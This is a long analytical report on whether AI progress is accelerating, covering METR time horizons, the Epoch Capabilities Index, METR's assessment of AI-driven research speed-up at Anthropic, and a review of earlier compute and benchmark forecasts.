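| o1 | 142.3 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points, or about a fifth, while the horizon became 45 times as long. Both columns measure the same progress, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 4.4 ECI points. Naam gives a similar figure, five points, for the 80% horizon.

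At five points per doubling, a steady gain of 15 points a year means that horizons double every four months. This growth is a straight line in points and an exponential curve in hours, but it isn't acceleration on either scale. The 2024 break, by contrast, appears on both scales, because a rise from 8 to 15 points a year shortens the doubling time from 7.5 months to 4, which is close to what METR found.

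Task length could grow faster than exponentially while the ECI rose in a straight line, if each doubling of task length required fewer ECI points than the last. For example, if successive doublings required 5, 4.5 and 4.05 points and the ECI rose 15 points a year, the doubling times would be 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months. Todd says many people expect this pattern, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A reader of his post objected that a junior developer who can finish a task of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project of several years.

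The link between points and hours doesn't appear to be constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose nearly as METR had assumed. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

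The leading models passed through this easy range between GPT-4 and o1, so their horizons overstated their progress in that period. This effect can't explain all of the fast growth, because horizons still doubled in less than four months between o1 and GPT-5, when they were already above 30 minutes. Growth in the ECI, which isn't calculated from human times, also sped up.

### Causes that don't require self-improvement

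Epoch AI attributes the break to the arrival of reasoning models, but the test can't separate the effects of several changes that happened within a few months. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and users allowed them more compute for each answer.

OpenAI's own figures support the view that the gains came from somewhere other than pretraining. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining results, measured by how well each model predicts text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. OpenAI's progress over that period must then have come almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining. However, OpenAI used little test text, and a change in how it splits text into tokens may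 have distorted the comparison. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact.

Increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning can speed up progress only for a while. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. A developer who starts at that ratio can increase reinforcement-learning compute 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can't keep growing much faster than the total compute budget.

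Even a temporary boost leaves a lasting gain. If horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they end up about 11 times as long as they would have been, and they keep that lead when growth returns to its old rate. By September 2026, growth in the ECI had not slowed to its old rate, so either the boost wasn't over or something else had replaced it. One possibility is pretraining, which OpenAI's figures show improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

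The choice of benchmarks also matters, because all three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the time horizon for relying on only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models it discusses, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. Developers train for these skills for commercial reasons, and one or two extra successes raise the horizon considerably. METR itself cautions that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks.

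Models remain much weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure the level of ability rather than its growth. Nobody has given models such tasks for long enough to know whether progress on them sped up in 2024.

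Naam compares the horizons with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI were 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind.

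OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. This is a short record from one company, and staff may give better models harder or vaguer tasks of the same length. But the slower growth is a good reason not to assume that a doubling of the time horizon on METR's tasks means a doubling in useful work.

### What slower growth in compute would do

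Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons and compute had both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If horizons follow a power law in compute, slower growth in compute would lengthen the doubling time of horizons by a predictable factor.

The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year. Growth would slow to one of the two lower rates if training runs stopped getting longer, and to the other if developers' compute grew only as fast as recent sales of AI chips.

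| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time, if 7 months at fivefold growth | Doubling time, if 4 months at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3.6-fold | 8.8 months | 5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 12.3 months | 7 months |

With the faster starting rate, the largest slowdown would return growth to about its pre-2024 pace. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then need about two years, instead of 14 months, to reach a working month of 167 hours.

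This calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats compute as the driver of all progress, including better algorithms, which researchers find partly by running experiments. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew far faster than before, but compute growth didn't speed up to match, so new methods can change how much progress each unit of compute produces. But if the speed-up came from moving compute into reinforcement learning, developers can't count on another like it.

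### The "jolting" hypothesis

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes that AI capability grows faster than exponentially. He looks for a "jolt", a positive third derivative of capability over time, which means that the acceleration of capability is itself increasing.

Orban generated artificial series with known shapes, some with jolts and some without, and checked whether a program could tell them apart. With little noise, the program found 95% of the jolts and wrongly reported jolts in 5% of the series without them. With a lot of noise, the figures were 85% and 15%. The paper contains no measurements of real AI systems. Orban lists benchmarks that could supply real data, but he acknowledges that the hypothesis has not yet been tested on them.

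A positive third derivative also isn't enough to show faster-than-exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year might grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its yearly increases are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the changes in those increases are 1, 2 and 4, and the changes in those changes are 1 and 2. These last numbers correspond to the third derivative, and they are positive even though the doubling time stays at one year. Orban himself notes that shrinking doubling times require more than a positive third derivative.

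He also defines a dimensionless version of the jolt,

$$J_N = \frac{C''' \, C}{C' \, C''},$$

where $C$ is capability and each prime stands for one derivative. This equals 1 for every exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola, $C = 1/(T - t)$, so a value that stayed above 1 would be much better evidence. Measuring it would be very hard. A third difference combines four measurements with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, which makes its random error about 4.5 times that of a single measurement if the errors are independent. Epoch AI's comparison of curves is a more practical test, because it uses real scores and needs no derivatives. It included a hyperbola and an exponential fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, and across the three measures that sped up, neither predicted as well as two straight lines.

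## How much of the speed-up AI itself causes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that the company's use of AI in its own research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR studied the question from inside the company, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of the answer.

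### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and data on training compute, spending on AI agents, staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data, according to passages from METR that Mowshowitz quotes.

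The unreleased models matter because a company can use a new model in its own research long before selling it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

### A steeper line in Anthropic's index

METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates the AECI from both internal and external benchmarks, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out, and outsiders can't run the internal ones.

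Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is a little rougher because it covers more than one index. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

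The result is more striking because METR's comparison period starts close to April 2024, when the public index began to rise faster. If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up a second time.

The scores of publicly released models show a speed-up less clearly. By Anthropic's figures, the AECI rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above it. The scores could therefore reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

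A single jump can look a lot like a faster trend. Suppose the index rises 13.6 points a year throughout, except for one extra jump of 5.8 points halfway through the last year. Depending on the method, someone who estimates that year's growth rate gets quite different answers:

| Method | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| Compare the first and last scores of the year | 1.4 times |
| Fit a line that starts from the old trend | 1.5 times |
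| Fit a separate line to that year's scores | 1.6 times |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the developer's report on how it tested the model) gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, only slightly more than a single jump could produce. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. But a single jump could still produce a speed-up of 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval.

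Independent tests of Models 2 to 4 would be the best way to find out why the two series differ. If Epoch AI scored the models on public benchmarks and their scores also rose about twice as fast as the old trend, the public series would have been late to show the speed-up. If their scores followed the old public trend, the internal benchmarks would be the more likely explanation, since developers can end up training for the tests they use every day. Both series could also be right. The public index follows the best model from any company, so one company can double its pace while it catches up without changing the overall trend much.

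### How METR judged AI's share

METR had reason to doubt that such a speed-up was possible, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out and progress depends heavily on growing compute. METR argues that a marked acceleration would therefore need some other input to grow remarkably fast. It is confident that training compute was not growing any faster than before. But Anthropic's use of AI had expanded enormously, and staff described large benefits from it in interviews and surveys.

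METR concluded from this and from evidence it couldn't publish that AI probably caused most of the current speed-up. Its best estimate is about 80%, which it calls very uncertain. A speed-up of 1.9 times adds 0.9 to the old pace. If the 80% figure is right and the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of that, and without the added help from AI, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.18 times its old pace. If the causes multiply instead, AI contributes a factor of 1.67 and everything else a factor of 1.14.

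The share is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew over time. The baseline is a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so the comparison doesn't measure how slow the company would be without AI.

The speed-up could have causes other than AI, even with faster growth in training compute ruled out. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, found a few unusually good ideas, or spent more compute on experiments. METR lists such factors among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration. It adds that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that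 AI was the cause.

Uncertainty about the size of the speed-up compounds uncertainty about AI's share of it. If progress is really 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI adds about 15% to the old pace. If progress is three times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI adds 160%.

The result also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR warns progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. METR also thinks the result could understate the speed-up, because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects and some of Anthropic's growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

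### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might hold progress back.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because a faster race would increase the risks METR was studying. But it also means the public is less likely to see strong evidence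 about what causes the speed-up than weak evidence.

More disclosure might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

METR's independence therefore matters. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress might attract investors. But a high figure could also bring the company closer to the limits in its own safety policy, so it had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. Mowshowitz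 adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises how Anthropic described its research speed-up in August. The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

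The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had passed its early warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including its position under the policy, within weeks of METR's study.

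### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

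The question is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict reading of an earlier claim that productivity at Anthropic had risen fourfold. Under that reading, Anthropic would be no worse off if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

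People often do more with AI without producing proportionally more value. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take hasn't done ten times as much useful work if two charts would have been enough. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains in earlier studies.

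Controlled trials should give better answers, but selection bias has made them less reliable. METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI and compared the times. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. More recent models speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but the trial can no longer measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Because the tasks with the largest gains were left out, the trial underestimates the speed-up.

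Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless concludes from the figure that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

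A simple model shows how much this assumption matters. In it, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times the code then gives $8^{0.5} = 2.8$ times the output if that share is one half, and 2 times if it is one third. But if half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the results fall to 2 and 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate in spring 2026 that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by about 1.6 times.

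Even a true 12-fold gain could leave a company progressing only about twice as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. And part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't make any larger. The table below assumes that labour and compute have equal weight in research, that compute is unchanged, and that research and larger training runs each supplied half of the earlier progress:

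| Productivity of research staff | Research output | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The last row is close to METR's estimate, but that doesn't confirm the 12-fold figure, because under other assumptions a different figure would match the estimate. If compute were a tighter limit (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the same 12-fold gain would multiply research output by only 1.8 and the overall pace by 1.4. No one can tell from self-reports how fast a company is progressing without also knowing how its research depends on compute.

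### What people still do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only slightly through work it does entirely alone. METR saw some signs that this independent work would soon contribute more. In McCandlish's summary of the findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic has tried to measure the change with an R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

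Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and he finds near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But with only two data points, many other forecasts are possible. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches about half in February 2027. If it follows an S-curve, with the odds growing by the same factor every six months, it reaches 92% by then. Growth in the index could also slow sharply, because a company will hand over the easiest work first. For the same reason, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without causing a quarter of the progress.

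OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

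Naam reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as showing almost no recent progress. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to, for two reasons. The tasks come from another company, and progress could double on well-specified tasks while barely changing on the messier ones that take up a researcher's day.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested that messier kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects ended similarly. Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. But the outcome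 fits the pattern at Anthropic, where AI does much of the programming while people decide what is worth trying and whether a result is sound.

Todd describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic suspected that further discussion would lower these numbers.

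### Whether the pace is still rising

The published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's study. They don't form a proper time series, because the first is a lower bound and the last includes more models. The interval around METR's figure contains all three.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop progress within the next 12 months, and it concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It has little confidence in this assessment because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Some expected obstacles, such as a shortage of human-written text around 2028, would come after those 12 months.

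The next year of scores should help show whether better tools sped up research once or keep speeding it up. The AECI will rise by about 27 points in a year if Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, and by about 54 if the pace doubles again. The difference between those two figures is far larger than the jump at Mythos.

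## Early forecasts compared with later language models

Forecasters who expected rapid or accelerating growth in AI predicted different things. Some extrapolated inputs, such as computing power per dollar or the compute used in the largest training run. Others predicted test scores, and a few predicted what AI would be useful for. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a 2018 extrapolation of training compute was far too high, while 2021 forecasts of test scores were far too low.

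### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he tested it on the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, plotting 49 machines from the twentieth century. Before 1950, that number doubled every three years. It doubled every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so his law predicts acceleration in the strict sense.

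He explained the pattern with a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to $W$, the knowledge of how to build computers, and the computers in use add to that knowledge. If $N$ is spending on computers and $c$ is a constant, then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,N\,W.$$

Knowledge grows exponentially if spending is constant, and its growth rate $cN$ rises every year if spending grows exponentially. In the model, a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge, so ideas never get harder to find. If they do, growing spending may only keep the growth rate from falling.

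Kurzweil also fitted a curve to his data, which gives a forecast that later figures can test:

$$\text{calculations per second for 1,000 dollars} = 10^{\,6 \,\times\, 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

On this curve, computing power per dollar grows 1.8-fold a year in 2000 and 2.2-fold in 2026. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar for AI chips has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so growth continued but did not keep accelerating.

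Computing power per dollar is also below the level Kurzweil forecast. He estimated that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. After adjusting for inflation, the graphics card that reached Moravec's lower threshold in 2022 falls short by a factor of more than 200. At a growth rate of 1.49-fold a year, closing a 200-fold gap takes about 13 years. A fair comparison would give a smaller gap, because Kurzweil was counting less precise calculations, which graphics cards do several times faster. His forecast that supercomputers would reach the same level by 2010 was only about three years early, as China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013.

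Kurzweil's forecasts about language have been more accurate than his forecast of prices. He expected computers to read and understand text by the second decade of this century and, in his 1999 book, to pass the Turing test routinely by 2029. In a 2025 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine, and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. However, Kurzweil wrongly thought the most promising way to obtain the software was to scan a brain and copy its design.

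Kurzweil applied his law to all technology, and it has failed badly in some areas outside computing. In his 1999 book, he predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but the world average that year was about 73.

### Smart and the end of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2016 it was slowing, and the futurist John Smart thought this would help AI. He told WIRED that once hardware stopped improving by itself, developers would move from "artificial" machine intelligence, which people engineer from the top down, to "natural" machine intelligence, which develops from the bottom up and improves itself (Perlongo, 2016, *Why the death of Moore's Law could give birth to more human-like machines*).

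Smart gave no quantity, rate or date, so his forecast can't be graded precisely. He was right about the direction, since systems that learn from data have replaced hand-written rules in most of AI. But this shift happened while hardware was growing faster than ever. The compute used to train leading language models has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

Slower improvement in single chips may still have contributed, because it gave developers a reason to run many chips at once, which suits neural networks. But the resulting systems are less independent than Smart's description suggests, because people still choose the network, the training method and most of the checks.

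### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as the image-recognition network AlexNet. Between 1959 and 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. Better chips explained part of the change, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

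OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but didn't forecast a date or a level. It noted that the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that such fast growth would soon make experiments unaffordable.

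Carey's warning held up. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum note from 2021, reports less than one doubling in training compute in the three years after 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend in 2021 would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

The gap has grown since then. AlphaGo Zero used about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, according to OpenAI's figures. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest runs nine years later would have used 3.6 billion times as much. The largest runs of 2026 are estimated at $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, only about 9,000 times as much, which means compute doubled roughly every eight months.

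The choice of starting point accounts for some of the error. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than almost anything else at the time, so a trend that ends with it looks too steep and the next trend, which starts from it, looks too flat. But Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a sister program and still finds a slowdown around 2018, though its exact date and size depend on the method. One plausible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

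Estimates for the slower period also depend on which models they include. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study that found a doubling time of 10 months for the largest models from 2015 onwards. Epoch AI's figure for leading language models since 2020 is 5.2 months. Both doubling times are well above 3.4 months.

This was an error about inputs. Someone who believed in 2018 that AI could improve only if compute kept growing tenfold a year would have expected progress to stall, but progress continued.

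### "The Colliding Exponentials of AI"

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 forum post, rejected the 3.4-month trend as unaffordable. If the trend had continued without better hardware, training runs would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2025. The post instead forecast three kinds of growth between 2020 and 2030 and multiplied them.

The post bases its estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 44-fold fall in seven years in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a finding that had also caused an error in Cotra's biological anchors forecast. That is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 180-fold in ten years (the post gives 160), which the post widens to a range of 100 to 1,000. The post also cites much faster gains. Transformers needed 61 times less compute than a network from three years earlier for the same translation quality, and AlphaZero needed 8 times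 less than AlphaGo Zero had a year earlier.

The author expected the largest training runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030, and called this an increase of 1,000 to 10,000 times. The author also put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million, which would make the increase only 220 to 2,200 times.

The hardware forecast of 8 to 13 times came partly from the chip designer Jim Keller, who said that transistors were shrinking to 0.6 of their size every two years instead of the traditional 0.5. Five steps at 0.6 give a factor of almost 13.

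The table compares these forecasts with current estimates. The last column shows where the current rates would lead if they held for the whole decade.

| Source of growth | Forecast for 2020–2030 | Forecast per year | Current estimate per year | Ten years at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100 to 1,000 times | 1.6 to 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 12,000 times |
| Budgets | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2.0 to 2.5 times | 3.5 times | 280,000 times |
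| Hardware | 8 to 13 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 54 times |
| All together | 800,000 to 130 million times | 3.9 to 6.5 times | 13 times | 170 billion times |

All three forecasts were too low. The estimate for algorithms comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The estimates for training costs and chip performance per dollar come from Epoch AI. Chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

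The budget forecast for 2030 has probably already come true in dollar terms. If compute per training run has grown 10,000-fold since 2020 while the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending per run rose about 900-fold, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to roughly $4 billion.

The last column is not a forecast, because a 280,000-fold rise in budgets would bring the cost of one run to more than a trillion dollars. In *AI 2030*, Epoch AI expects exponential growth in compute, investment and data to continue until 2030, but growth could remain exponential even if some rates fell.

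Despite the title, nothing in the post implies acceleration, because three steady exponentials multiplied together give another steady exponential.

### The objections to the post

Readers criticized the algorithm forecast most. One argued that a problem becomes much easier to solve efficiently once someone has solved it. Researchers had spent years tuning their methods on the same images that AlexNet learned from, so the 44-fold gain might not carry over to other problems. An engineer could even build a circuit that runs only AlexNet and make it 100 or 1,000 times faster, but this would not bring general AI any closer. The same reader remarked that people can always find exponential or logarithmic improvement if they look for it.

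Another reader divided algorithmic progress into two kinds: using less compute to do known things and using less compute to explore new ones. Only the second brings new abilities closer, and he guessed that each made up about half of past gains. The author replied that the estimate covered essentially only the first kind, and later added a note to the post saying, "I feel less confident and bullish about algorithmic progress now."

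That loss of confidence came just before algorithms began to improve faster than forecast. But the 700-fold gain doesn't refute the objection, because it too measures how little compute developers need to repeat an old result. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the switch to transformers helped mainly in large training runs suggests that a fixed old target can also understate progress. Readers were right that the measure was poor, though it wasn't clear whether it would overstate or understate progress.

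Readers also found an error. The post extended GPT-3's benchmark scores to much larger models as if the necessary compute rose in proportion to model size, but it rises faster because larger models also need more training text. A second reader added that OpenAI had trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, which wasted compute on the small ones and made the benefit of extra compute look too large. The author removed that part of the forecast.

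One reader, who sold machine-learning work to companies, objected that the world had hardly more technology "powered" by AI than in the 1980s, and that published gains tended to vanish when people applied them to slightly different problems. He recommended measuring progress by what customers pay for. The post's forecast has done well by that measure. It suggested that translation and programming assistants could justify training runs costing a billion dollars, and companies now pay for runs of that size largely because customers buy help with programming. However, revenue doesn't measure how much more work gets done.

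### Predicting text as well as a person

To translate the compute forecast into ability, the post borrowed an estimate from the writer Gwern. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks would keep getting more intelligent as developers scaled them up. He made a rough guess that people predict text about twice as well as GPT-3, meaning with half the loss, and used the power law from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to calculate how much compute would close the gap:

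$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Reaching a loss of 0.86 takes about 2.2 million times as much compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached that level in about 2027, which Gwern thought a little unlikely. The post's own range for 2030 started at 800,000 times GPT-3's compute, so its author concluded that AI systems could match people at predicting text by then.

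The target is about $7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, some 500 times the raw compute of the largest runs of 2026. Six years of algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year would narrow that gap by a factor of about 270, so the newest models are within a factor of about two of the target in effective compute.

But Gwern's guess at human performance, which set the target, was wrong. It relied on unsourced claims by OpenAI and on old comparisons between people and weaker models. In 2022, Redwood Research asked people to guess the next word in ordinary web text and found that they did worse than even small language models. By this measure, GPT-3 was already superhuman in 2020. People rarely practise guessing exact words, while a network is trained only on that task during pretraining and retains far more text than anyone can read.

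Halving the loss may also be impossible. The power law Gwern used sets no lower limit on the loss. If there is a sizeable limit, like the one in the corrected Chinchilla formula, the 2.2-million-fold estimate is far too low.

Text prediction has also become a poor guide to usefulness. OpenAI's text-prediction figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are similar, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Gwern later wrote in a forum discussion that only information theorists care about perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. He regretted that no better measure improved as smoothly.

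### Forecasts of test scores

Some forecasts fixed the test, the date and the scoring rule in advance, which makes them easier to grade. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid the forecasting company Hypermind to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. He compared the first forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
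|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

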